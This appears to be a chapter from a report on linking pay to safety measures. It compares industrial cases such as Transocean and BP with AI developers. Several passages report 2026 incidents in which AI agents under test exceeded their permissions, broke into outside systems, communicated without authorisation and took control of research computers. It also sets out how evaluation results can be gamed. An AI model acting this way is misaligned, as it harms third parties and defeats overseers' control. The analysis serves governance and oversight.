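People often sum up these problems as Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart originally observed in 1975 that statistical relationships in monetary policy tended to break down once the authorities relied on them for control. The popular version is too sweeping, because a score can lose some information and still be useful, as it does above when b is 1. It also combines several different failures. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four of them in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

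Regressional Goodhart can arise from noise in a measure alone, even if nobody cheats. If a developer gives a bonus to whichever of its twenty teams has the best safety score, the winner will usually have been lucky as well as good. Its score will probably fall the following year even if its work doesn't change. The top scorer may still be the company's best guess at the safest team, but the score exaggerates its lead.

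In extremal Goodhart, a relationship between a measure and its goal holds in the ordinary range but fails at the extremes. Among models in everyday use, those that refuse more dangerous requests may well be safer. But a team paid for every additional refusal could train its model to refuse almost anything that mentions a weapon or a computer virus. The model's refusal score would be close to perfect, but it would not help a hospital remove a virus from its network.

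Causal Goodhart arises when a measure is correlated with a goal but raising the measure does not advance the goal. Careful teams may write longer safety reports because they have found more problems to discuss. If the developer starts paying for longer reports, reports will get longer, but its models will be no safer. The staff writing the reports may believe they are doing what the company wants.

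In adversarial Goodhart, someone who understands the measure exploits it for her own ends, as when an engineer trains a model on the wording of a 500-request test to secure a launch bonus. Rules against cheating might stop her, but they would not address the lucky team, the model that refuses the hospital, or the padded reports. Capping the bonus for refusals would help the hospital, and measuring teams over several years would reduce the effect of luck.

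### When a distorted measure is better than none

In the engineer's example, even a weak bonus based on a poor measure is better than no bonus. Without a bonus, the engineer does no work and the surplus is zero. The best bonus gives a positive surplus however easy the test is to game, though the surplus falls from 0.1 when k is 2 to 0.005 when k is 10. At k = 10, the cost of running the test could easily exceed the gain.

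The company needs a fair idea of how easy the test is to game. When k is 2, any bonus rate above 0.4 leaves it worse off than paying no bonus. A company that believed k was 1 would set a rate of 0.5. If k were actually 2, it would lose 0.125 but could mistake the plan for a success because the score would be 2.5. A developer that is unsure about k should therefore start with a low rate.

Gaming must also do little harm beyond wasting effort. Suppose each unit of gaming removes half a unit of safety, perhaps because colleagues see a better test result and stop looking for a weakness that is still there. When k is 2, the engineer does two units of gaming for every unit of safety work, so the harm exactly cancels the benefit and the best bonus is zero.

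The example also assumes that she would do no safety work without a bonus. Many people take safety jobs because they care about the work. For them, the relevant comparison is Holmstrom and Milgrom's, between the value of the measured work and the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The bonus can still be worthwhile if the unmeasured tasks matter little or the employee hardly neglects them.

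A distorted measure can do better still when the tasks help each other. In an example from Budde, only one of two tasks has direct value, but the measure rewards both equally. That measure can deliver at most half of the best possible surplus if the tasks are independent, but three quarters if doing more of either task makes the other easier. At a developer, the two tasks might be fixing weaknesses and keeping detailed records of attempted attacks. The records protect nobody by themselves, but they make weaknesses easier to find, so a bonus that counts both is less wasteful than it looks. For an employee who dislikes risk strongly enough, the distorted measure in Budde's example outperforms a perfectly aligned one, because it responds more strongly to her work, relative to its noise.

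These conditions favour some safety bonuses over others. A developer might pay a team for fixing reported security flaws within 30 days and have an outsider retest each one. Faking a fix would then take nearly as much work as making one, and engineers who fix flaws may learn where to look for the next one. The team could still neglect flaws that nobody has reported, so the bonus should be modest. A bonus for passing a fixed test whose wording the engineers already know is much harder to justify, because they can game it in days and it may miss the weaknesses that matter most.

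## What happened when other industries paid for safety

Oil companies and manufacturers linked pay to safety long before large AI models existed. When some of these schemes failed, accident investigators and financial regulators made the companies explain how the schemes had worked. Few studies show whether the pay itself changed anyone's behaviour.

### Transocean's "best year"

Transocean, an offshore drilling contractor, paid its executives a safety bonus for 2010. On 20 April of that year, an explosion on its Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven people, nine of them Transocean employees.

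According to Transocean's *Form 10-K/A* (2011), an amended annual report, a quarter of each executive's target cash bonus depended on safety, half on cash flow, and the rest on building new rigs and installing business software. The company split the safety quarter equally between two measures, both calculated per 200,000 hours worked. One was the number of injuries needing more than first aid. The other added up points for how much harm each incident could have done, from 1 for first aid to 30 for a death.

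| Measure | Target | 2010 result | Payout under the formula | Payout after the board committee stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury rate | 0.73 | 0.74 | 95.2% | 0% |
| Severity rate | 38.0 | 35.35 | 134.8% | 134.8% |
| Safety overall | | | 115% | 67.4% |

Under the formula, the executives had beaten their safety target in the year of the explosion. Chief executive Steven Newman recommended that the board's pay committee cancel the half of the safety award that depended on the injury rate, and the committee agreed. Newman's award fell from $239,232 to $139,378.

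The formula produced this result because it averaged the rig with about 130 others. In a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Transocean's general counsel, Deeming (2011), gave the Deepwater Horizon's severity rate as 677.7, about 19 times the rate for the whole fleet. But the rig contributed only 383 of the fleet's 7,133 severity points. Without it, the fleet's rate would have been about 33.5 and the payout for severity about 159%. Including the rig cost Newman roughly $25,000, while his long-term share award had a target value of $5.4 million.

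The injury rate was even cruder, because it counted a death the same as a cut that needed stitches. A rate of 0.74 meant about 149 injuries across the fleet, so the nine deaths made up 6% of the count. The severity rate excluded the two people who died while working for other companies, and it assigned no points for spilled oil.

In its 2011 proxy statement, Transocean said that by these measures it had "recorded the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". The injury rate had fallen every year since 2002, from 1.74 to 0.74. But deaths had risen from none in 2007 to two in 2008, four in 2009 and nine in 2010, matching the highest figure since 2000. All nine deaths in 2010 came from one explosion, so the number of deaths is a noisy measure. The injury rate was much less noisy, but it gave little indication of the risk of an explosion.

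The severity rate was meant to address this by scoring what could have happened as well as what did. It relied on incident reports from the managers of the rigs involved, which the company then reviewed. In 2009, Transocean stopped making allowances for mitigating factors when calculating the rate. It had reported a rate of 34.0 for 2008, which would have been about 43.5 under the new method. Whether 2010 was better or worse than 2008 depends on which of these two figures is used.

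The committee could override the formula, and its decisions were hard to predict from the number of deaths. It cancelled the whole safety award after two deaths in 2008, the executives' entire cash bonus after four in 2009, and half of the safety award after nine in 2010. Deeming explained that the 2009 deaths had occurred within a short time of each other in four regions, and that in 2010 the committee had acted despite better fleet-wide statistics. The total cash bonus for 2010 was only 44.8% of target, mostly because of poor results on the other measures.

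The executives gave up more money after the public reacted. Transocean filed the proxy statement on Friday 1 April 2011. By Monday, gCaptain reports, executive vice president Ihab Toma had conceded that some of its wording "may have been insensitive". On Tuesday the five top executives said they would donate their safety bonuses to a memorial fund for the victims' families. *Transocean’s safety-bonus buffoonery* (Barr, 2011) put the donation at more than $250,000, out of combined pay of $19.6 million. Deeming's figures for the same five people add up to $335,771. The executives gave up this money by choice, as Satya Nadella did when he asked Microsoft's board to cut his bonus. In February, the committee had already raised Newman's salary by $200,000, which was more than his safety award.

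Shareholders had to wait for the numbers behind Transocean's "best year" claim. SEC staff questioned the company about it repeatedly from April 2011. The company's reply (Transocean, 2011) shows that in November they were still asking it to publish the history of deaths and the Deepwater Horizon's severity rate. The amended annual report included the rate, 677.7, but only as the highest for any rig, without naming the Deepwater Horizon in that passage.

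### BP's Texas City refinery

Five years earlier, BP had also relied on injury rates. On 23 March 2005, a drum at its Texas City refinery overfilled with flammable liquid, which shot out of a stack and exploded (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2025). The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the board's original report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

Safety engineers distinguish personal safety, which covers accidents such as falls and vehicle collisions, from process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials contained so that they don't leak, burn or explode. A refinery can improve personal safety by enforcing rules on ladders and protective gear, and staff will see the injury rate fall within months. Process safety problems, such as a faulty gauge or an overdue repair, may hurt nobody for years.

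BP set up an independent panel under former US secretary of state James Baker after an urgent recommendation from the Chemical Safety Board. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) examined all five of the company's US refineries. Izundu reported that the panel found significant improvements in personal safety, but concluded that BP had wrongly taken falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable. The injury rates reflected a real improvement, but they did not measure the risk of process safety failures like the one that killed 15 people.

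The refinery also tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress. GAO cites the panel's finding that workers feared reprisals for reporting potentially risky conditions. It is harder to say how much the bonus contributed. Managers who took the injury rate as a measure of process safety would have been wrong even if nobody's pay had depended on it. But the bonus did give workers a reason to keep the rate low, and it didn't reward them for pointing out hazards that had not yet hurt anyone.

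BP had better safety information than the injury rate. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, said that BP's executives and board either did not receive process safety audits and risk information or failed to respond to them (Claims Journal, 2007). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* reports that OSHA conducted only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, although the refinery had fatal accidents between 1985 and 2005.

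After the Texas City refinery explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that BP appoint a director with expertise in process safety, improve its incident reporting and adopt new indicators. Twenty years later, the agency saw significant progress across the industry. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* lists safer placement of trailers and a standard on worker fatigue among the examples. Companies can adopt both without tying pay to injury counts.

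### Bonuses for workers who report few injuries

A bonus for a low injury rate can also make the rate less accurate. Suppose each member of a crew of 20 will receive $500 if nobody reports an injury this quarter. A worker who sprains her wrist and reports it loses $500 and costs her colleagues another $9,500. She can save everyone's bonus by saying nothing. A broken leg would be harder to hide, so the bonus would mainly suppress reports of smaller injuries, and those reports might have warned the company about a hazard.

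This argument is plausible, but GAO found little evidence for it in 2012. GAO calls such schemes rate-based, as opposed to behaviour-based schemes, which reward actions such as reporting a near miss or suggesting an improvement. It reviewed 26 studies of workplace safety published between 2001 and 2011, and only six tested incentive schemes. Two of the six tested whether the schemes affected reporting, and both found no effect.

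Only one of those two studies looked at rate-based schemes. It measured nurses' perceptions and memories of how often people at their workplaces reported injuries, rather than the reports themselves. A nurse might not know about an injury that a colleague had hidden, so the study does little to show that rate-based bonuses are harmless.

The other four studies are no more decisive. Three found that incentive schemes reduced injuries, but two of these combined both types of scheme, so they can't show which type worked. In the third, behaviour-based schemes reduced the injury rate and rate-based schemes had no effect. All three acknowledged that workers might under-report injuries. This is a serious problem when the injury rate is the outcome, because the rate falls by the same amount whether a company prevents ten injuries or its workers hide ten. Researchers would need workers' medical records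 to tell the difference, and they usually can't get them.

GAO also interviewed more than 50 experts and industry officials, several of whom thought that rate-based schemes could discourage reporting, especially when the reward was large, the injury was easy to hide and the whole team stood to lose. A study of drug tests after accidents gives this some indirect support. It found signs that the tests discouraged workers from reporting minor injuries that were easy to conceal. Drug tests differ from bonuses, but both give workers a personal reason not to report an injury.

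GAO estimated that 22% of US manufacturers, and 45% of large ones, had a rate-based bonus scheme in 2010, while 14% of manufacturers had a behaviour-based scheme. Among manufacturers that made goods under contract, 38% of those whose customers asked for their injury rates before signing had a rate-based scheme, compared with 13% of the others. A supplier that could lose a contract over its injury rate has more reason to pay its workers to keep the rate down. But the gap may also reflect firm size, since customers may ask larger firms more often and larger firms are more likely to have these schemes.

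#### The regulator's changing position

OSHA has changed its approach more than once. In June 2011 it banned bonuses based on injury rates at companies in its Voluntary Protection Programs, which exempt employers with exemplary safety systems from routine inspections. In March 2012 it warned employers more widely that rewarding workers for few injuries might break its rules on retaliation and record-keeping, according to Bracewell's *Employer Safety Incentive Programs Might be Unlawful*. Downs and Conn report that OSHA's head at the time, David Michaels, also disapproved of bonuses for managers who reduced injury rates.

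In 2016 OSHA issued a rule against retaliating against workers who report injuries. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs* (2018), took OSHA's explanation of the rule to mean that safety incentive schemes were generally suspect. Two years after the rule, under a new administration, OSHA relaxed its position. Stille (2018), in *Clarification of OSHA’s Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs*, told OSHA's regional offices that an employer could withhold a bonus over a reported injury if it had taken adequate precautions to make workers feel free to report.

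Stille adds that a written promise not to retaliate may not be enough, particularly when a worker stands to lose a large reward. Employers could also reward people for identifying hazards, train everyone in their right to report, and measure how willing workers are to do so. The memo cites no studies of whether these precautions work. If a company pays $20 for reporting a hazard and $500 for an injury-free quarter, the smaller reward is unlikely to offset the incentive to hide injuries.

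OSHA itself also rewards low injury rates. Its Voluntary Protection Programs still recognise workplaces partly for having low rates, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA updates VPP policy* (2026), which reports on a June 2026 revision. The 2011 ban stopped participating employers from giving workers bonuses for low rates, but the employers still had a reason to want them.

### Environmental and social goals in executive pay

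Many large companies now link part of executive pay to environmental and social goals, from cutting emissions to improving workplace safety. They provide a much larger sample than one drilling company or refinery.

In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita examined the use of environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals in executive pay at the large US companies in the S&P 100 index. Slightly more than half used such goals to set the chief executive's pay. Bebchuk and Tallarita conclude that in almost every case it was difficult or impossible for outsiders to tell whether the goals gave executives a useful incentive or simply paid them more. They also object that the goals usually cover only a few concerns of a few groups, so executives may neglect the rest.

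Executives seldom miss their environmental and social targets. In *ESG Overperformance?* (2024), Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett studied companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. Among those that disclosed their results, about 2% missed every environmental and social target, while about 22% missed every financial one.

Easy targets would produce that gap, but so would differences in the number of targets and in how much control a company has over the outcome. Profits depend on interest rates and competitors, whereas a company can usually make sure that every manager attends a training course. And if a company has three independent targets, each with a 20% chance of being missed, the chance that it misses all three is less than 1%. Whatever the cause, an investor learns little from hearing that executives met a goal that hardly anyone misses, and would learn more from the individual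 targets, the previous year's results and the name of whoever did the scoring.

Other evidence is more favourable. In *Corporate Governance and the Rise of Integrating Corporate Social Responsibility Criteria in Executive Compensation* (2019), Caroline Flammer, Bryan Hong and Dylan Minor followed S&P 500 companies from 2004 to 2013. After companies added social and environmental criteria to executive pay, their emissions fell, and they produced more green innovations and rose in value. These outcomes are more informative than a board's own score of its chief executive, because a board can't reduce emissions by giving a generous score.

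Companies choose whether to link pay to emissions, which makes the effect of the pay hard to isolate. Suppose emissions fall by 10% at companies that adopt an emissions goal and by 4% at similar companies that don't. The pay caused the extra six points only if the adopters would have cut emissions by just 4% without it. Comparing each company with its own past accounts for constant differences, such as a chemical firm polluting more than a bank, but not for changes that happen at the same time as the goal. For example, a board may hire a chief executive who wants to replace the company's old boilers and add an emissions target to her contract in the same year. The new boilers would then reduce emissions with or without the bonus.

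The study is therefore good evidence that companies with these goals tend to improve, but weaker evidence that paying for the goals causes the improvement. Researchers could test for causation if companies did not decide who received the incentive, as in an experiment in Gujarat, India, that changed how a random group of pollution auditors were paid. It is also easier to tie pay to emissions than to the prevention of disasters, because a factory emits something every day.

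### Boeing after 2024

Boeing has made one of the largest recent changes to safety-linked pay. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 during an Alaska Airlines flight. That March, the company told employees in its commercial aircraft business that safety and quality would determine 60% of their annual bonus, which had previously depended mostly on financial results.

A weight of 60% makes the choice of measures more important. Boeing can count defects and unfinished work on the production line every week. These counts are more closely tied to the causes of a missing or loose part than injury rates are to the causes of an explosion. But an inspector whose bonus depends on the number of defects has a reason to record fewer of them, just as an injured worker may have a reason not to report an injury.

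The effect of the new bonus is hard to isolate. After the accident, the US aviation regulator limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, and it raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. Boeing could not sell more of its most important product until it had satisfied the regulator about quality, which was probably a stronger incentive than any bonus plan. Boeing also replaced its chief executive in August 2024. The decision to raise the limit suggests that production had improved, but the bonus, the limit and the change of chief executive could each have contributed.

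### Which failures carry over to AI developers

A frontier developer could easily repeat BP's choice of indicator. Suppose it pays staff to reduce how often its chatbot gives offensive or mildly harmful answers. It has millions of conversations to measure, and good work would lower the rate within weeks. The rate could fall every year while the company neglected the controls that stop its AI agents from breaking into other companies' systems. The staff would have earned their bonuses with useful work, but the board might wrongly conclude that the company had become safer overall.

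Averaging incidents, as Transocean did, would also obscure a severe event at an AI developer. If a developer ran 50 million agent sessions in a year and counted breaches per million sessions, an attack like the one on Hugging Face in July 2026 would raise the rate by 0.02. Weighting breaches by severity would help only a little if the scale had a maximum score, because the worst event could still count no more than a handful of minor ones. Transocean counted a death the same as ten injuries that needed medical treatment.

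Staff at an AI developer may find it easier to suppress a report than factory workers do. An injured welder has a wound and perhaps a medical record, and US law generally requires her employer to log the injury. An engineer who sees a model try to get around its permissions may be the only person who has read that transcript, and she can describe what happened as a bug. But if the company keeps its transcripts, an auditor can search them later without relying on her memory, whereas OSHA's inspectors had to interview workers and compare medical records with employers' logs.

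Companies that set their own goals and judge their own results, as Anthropic did with its goal for testing its safeguards, are likely to have easy targets. Financial targets at least rest on audited accounts and common accounting rules. AI safety has no comparable standard, so a board could set an easy goal without investors noticing.

Other industries also have much longer records. Transocean could compare 2010 with ten earlier years, using industry association definitions that other drilling companies also used. AI developers have no settled definition of a recordable incident and no agreed way to adjust for size, such as by users, conversations or hours of agent activity. Their products also change faster than drilling rigs, which may work for decades. A new model can behave differently from one released six months earlier, so the older model's incident rate may be a poor guide to the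 new one's.

AI developers have one advantage over Transocean, which could not stage real rig explosions to test how well its crew and equipment would cope. A developer can measure its defences against a disaster that has never happened by running a thousand staged attacks on a model before releasing it. Such a test is a better basis for pay than an injury rate only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use.

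## Incident records as a basis for pay

An incident record describes what models did to real systems, so a board using it doesn't have to assume that models behave the same way in tests as in use. But pay can influence everyone who decides whether an incident is recorded.

### How an incident becomes a number

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a supplier's database. Two days later, an alert leads an engineer to the agent's transcript, and she has to decide whether it shows a software fault or a serious incident. If she calls it serious, her manager tells the executives, and the company tells the supplier and perhaps the public. A bonus for having few incidents gives people at each step a reason to play the incident down or not report it.

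| Step | How staff could lower the count |
|---|---|
| The incident occurs | Contain agents better, or cancel risky but useful tests |
| Someone detects it | Monitor less, or stop searching old transcripts |
| Someone classifies it | Call it a fault, or merge several incidents into one |
| Someone reports it inside the company | Fix the problem quietly |
| The company discloses it | Wait until after the bonus date |

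Only better containment makes anyone safer. The other responses lower the count just as effectively, and most of them are cheaper.

### What a clean year shows

Suppose one developer averages 0.1 serious incidents a year and another averages 0.2. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of a year without one is e^(−rate), which is 90% for the safer developer and 82% for the riskier one. A no-incident bonus would therefore reward the riskier developer in more than four years out of five.

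If a board initially thought its company was equally likely to be either of these, then after one clean year it should be only 52.5% confident that the company is the safer one. Ten clean years in a row would raise that to 73%.

Suppose the board wants to know whether the company's incident rate is above a benchmark of 0.1 a year. It will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 0.2. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, it needs about 91 years of records. A company at the benchmark would expect about nine incidents in that time, and one at the higher rate about 18. The board would conclude that the rate is too high if it counted 15 or more. Comparing two developers whose rates are both unknown takes roughly 180 years of records from each.

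By pooling their incident records, ten developers could collect 91 years of data in about nine years, but the data would give their average incident rate, which can't be used to decide whose executives deserve a bonus.

All of this assumes that the developers detect every incident. In practice:

recorded rate = true rate × share detected × share classified as serious × share reported

If the riskier developer detects only half of its incidents, its recorded rate is 0.1, the same as the rate for a safer developer that detects all of its own. More years of data would not help the board tell them apart, because the two recorded rates would still match.

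Suppose an executive at the riskier developer receives a $1 million bonus for each year without a recorded incident. If the company detects every incident, halving the true incident rate would raise her pay by an average of $86,000 a year. Halving the share of incidents that the company detects would raise it by the same amount. If the company detects half of its incidents, improving its monitoring to catch 90% would cost her about $70,000 a year.

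A board could correct for this if it knew what share of incidents was detected. To estimate that share, it could have someone stage 20 harmless incidents without warning the monitoring team. If the team caught 12, the board could use 60% as a rough estimate, although real incidents may be harder to spot than staged ones.

### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, while the company was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In its technical report, OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to other unexpected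 activity by its agents, and on 20 July they linked the agents to the attack.

So Hugging Face, the victim, noticed first. OpenAI might still have found out without Hugging Face's announcement, because its investigators came across Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind.

Anthropic found its incidents through its own review, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and by the next day had identified three breaches of outside organisations, the earliest from April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

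OpenAI also learned of a breach in Australia by searching old records. On 18 June, one of its agents researching medical spending accessed non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. The company found the breach in August, during a review that followed the Hugging Face attack. At a parliamentary hearing in October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

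| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September, from Australia's prime minister |

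By 30 June, the Medicare breach and the earliest of Anthropic's breaches had already happened, but neither developer knew. If either company had offered a bonus for an incident-free year ending on that date, it would have paid it in good faith.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard a company searches. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and Information Age reports that the company is spending over $500,000 a day on computing to review old records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) says that part of the review goes back to November 2025. An executive whose bonus fell with each discovery would have a reason to search back only as far as, say, May 2026.

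### How many incidents, and how serious

Anthropic reported three incidents, one for each affected organisation. They involved six test runs, four of which affected the same organisation. All six went wrong after a misunderstanding with a contractor left the test machines connected to the internet. A bonus that fell by $50,000 per incident would fall by $50,000 in total if the board counted causes, $150,000 if it counted affected organisations and $300,000 if it counted test runs.

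The company also had to classify the incidents. It considers them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because it had told its models that they had no internet access. This is reasonable, although in all four runs against one organisation the model identified the systems as real and continued anyway. If the alignment team's bonus depended only on alignment failures, the team's pay would depend on how the company classified the incidents.

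Severity is no easier to settle, because the known facts keep changing. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events by July. On 26 August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated without permission, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI reported the same day that agents had also taken administrator control of a cluster of its research computers. A severity score from July would therefore have been too low, although a count of incidents would have been one in both months.

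Even the August figures may be incomplete. Wijk and his colleagues, who came from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, took no payment from OpenAI. But they had only six days on its premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit did not cover the attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's handling of the incident. An embedded evaluator with continuing access might face fewer of these limits.

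In the Medicare case, the people involved disagreed about severity despite having the same facts. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records, and the Australian agency that runs the portal rated the impact "low". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The agency was judging the leaked data, while Albanese was also responding to a foreign company's AI having broken into a government website and the company's delay in disclosing it.

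The classification affected who heard about the breach. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes Kwon's explanation that staff had seen it as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. The staff emailed the agency's inbox for tip-offs from the public.

### Whether disclosure should lower or raise pay

OpenAI sent that email 84 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its security team had documented it. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* shows from official emails that the Australian government then took another nine days to inform the prime minister's office.

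In another case, outside researchers disclosed an incident before OpenAI did. On 4 September, they published evidence that the company's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. The company responded that the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. California requires companies to report "critical" AI incidents but sets a high threshold, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

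If disclosure is largely voluntary, cutting an executive's pay for each disclosed incident gives her a reason to keep quiet. Suppose disclosing an incident costs her D, hiding it costs her C if it comes out, and p is the chance that it does. On money alone, she should disclose only if:

D < p × C

If someone can lose at most a $1 million bonus for hiding an incident, and the incident has a 25% chance of coming out, disclosing it leaves them financially better off only if the penalty for disclosure is below $250,000. If the chance is 5%, the penalty has to be below $50,000. Conscience, the law and fear of a scandal make disclosure more attractive than this calculation suggests, but the penalty still has to be small when outsiders are unlikely to find the incident themselves, as with the Medicare portal.

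Raising pay for disclosure would instead let executives profit from failures they could have prevented. An executive who earned $50,000 for each incident she disclosed could also report Anthropic's three incidents as six.

A board could instead make a modest deduction for the incident and a much larger one for delay. For example, an executive might lose $30,000 if the company told the victim within 48 hours of finding the breach, $200,000 if it took longer, and the whole bonus if it hid the breach. Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI had alerted the state of New South Wales to a later breach within 48 hours, so the deadline is achievable. An arbitrator could check whether the company met it by comparing the time of the alert that revealed the breach with the time of the email to the victim.

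Timing should start with the alert. If it started when staff classified the event as an incident, they could prevent it from starting by not classifying the event. A staff member in the Australian minister's office, citing news reports, wrote that OpenAI planned to publish incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12. Under such a rule, someone at OpenAI would still decide when an incident is ready.

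### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Near misses are more common than serious incidents, so a difference between developers' rates takes less time to detect. If the two developers had 10 and 20 near misses a year instead of 0.1 and 0.2 serious incidents, the 91-year test would take 11 months.

Near-miss counts can be used to compare two companies' safety only if near misses rise and fall with serious incidents and both companies report them equally well. A team that reports 40 near misses may be more dangerous than one that reports five, or it may be more open. Paying teams for low counts would mostly encourage them to stay silent, like workers who hide injuries to protect a bonus.

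Paying people to report near misses avoids that problem, but the events before the Hugging Face attack suggest that reports may not be enough. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in late May, an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to one of the cyber tests, and the on-call responders told them they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system. Staff fixed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. The leaders handling the July incident did not understand the significance of what the other team had seen in May.

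OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

A bonus for reporting might have brought the May observations to more people's attention. It would not have changed the decision on 27 June, when the responders investigated an alert and let the test continue. A bonus for investigating alerts promptly would have rewarded those responders. To pay for good decisions, the company would need someone to review them after the outcome was known and judge fairly what the responders could have known at the time.

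### Staff who report

Anthropic says its review followed a "blameless postmortem culture", in which investigators look for causes without punishing the people involved. This makes it safer for an engineer to admit a mistake. It also limits how far a company can tie her pay to the incident, since a deduction is a form of blame.

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company suspected them of leaking information about the design of its models, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Korbak had been on the team working with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him he had broken its trust by dealing with a third party through unapproved channels. In Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers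 in dispute over AI risks*, he replies that talking to METR was his job.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Its 9 October statement, reproduced in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but gives no details. The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

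Outside commentators have mostly sided with the researchers. Koch and two others who have worked in a frontier lab or helped AI whistleblowers argue in an opinion piece, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), that the dismissals show the danger of letting developers police themselves. Wiblin, a podcast host, thinks the reasons the three researchers say they were given were probably a pretext. Neither Koch nor Wiblin has seen OpenAI's evidence, which the company has not published.

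Incident records depend on what the remaining staff believe will happen to them if they report. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He is a party to the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff that would test his claim. But even a mild fear could outweigh a bonus. If an engineer has $1.5 million in unvested stock and thinks reporting an incident would raise her chance of dismissal by 2 percentage points, she expects to lose $30,000 by reporting it.

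Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how their staff may deal with auditors. A rule naming the approved channels and the information staff may share would reduce the engineer's risk without any payment to her.

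## Model evaluations as a basis for pay

A developer that runs its own tests doesn't have to wait for someone to report a failure. But people make several choices between identifying a danger and paying a bonus based on a test score, and most of those choices can raise the score without making the model safer.

### From a hazard to a bonus

Suppose an executive receives $500,000 if a new AI agent passes a test of whether it stays within its permissions. The table shows the stages of that test, from choosing the hazard to releasing the model.

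| Step | Who usually chooses | What someone paid on the result could do within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The developer, in its safety framework | Leave a hazard that the model handles badly until next year |
| Tasks | The developer's testers or an outside evaluator | Pick situations that resemble the model's training |
| Effort to draw out the model's abilities | The testers, using the access the developer gives them | Allow fewer attempts, less computing power or simpler tools |
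| Scoring rule | Whoever writes the test | Leave out unclear answers, or count them as safe |
| Threshold | The developer | Set it just beyond the score the model will probably get |
| Decision | Executives | Order another run, or grant an exception |

Nobody has to falsify anything to do these things. Ordering another run is perhaps the easiest. A borderline model with a 30% chance of passing each run has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three runs, and one pass may be enough for the bonus if the plan doesn't specify which run counts.

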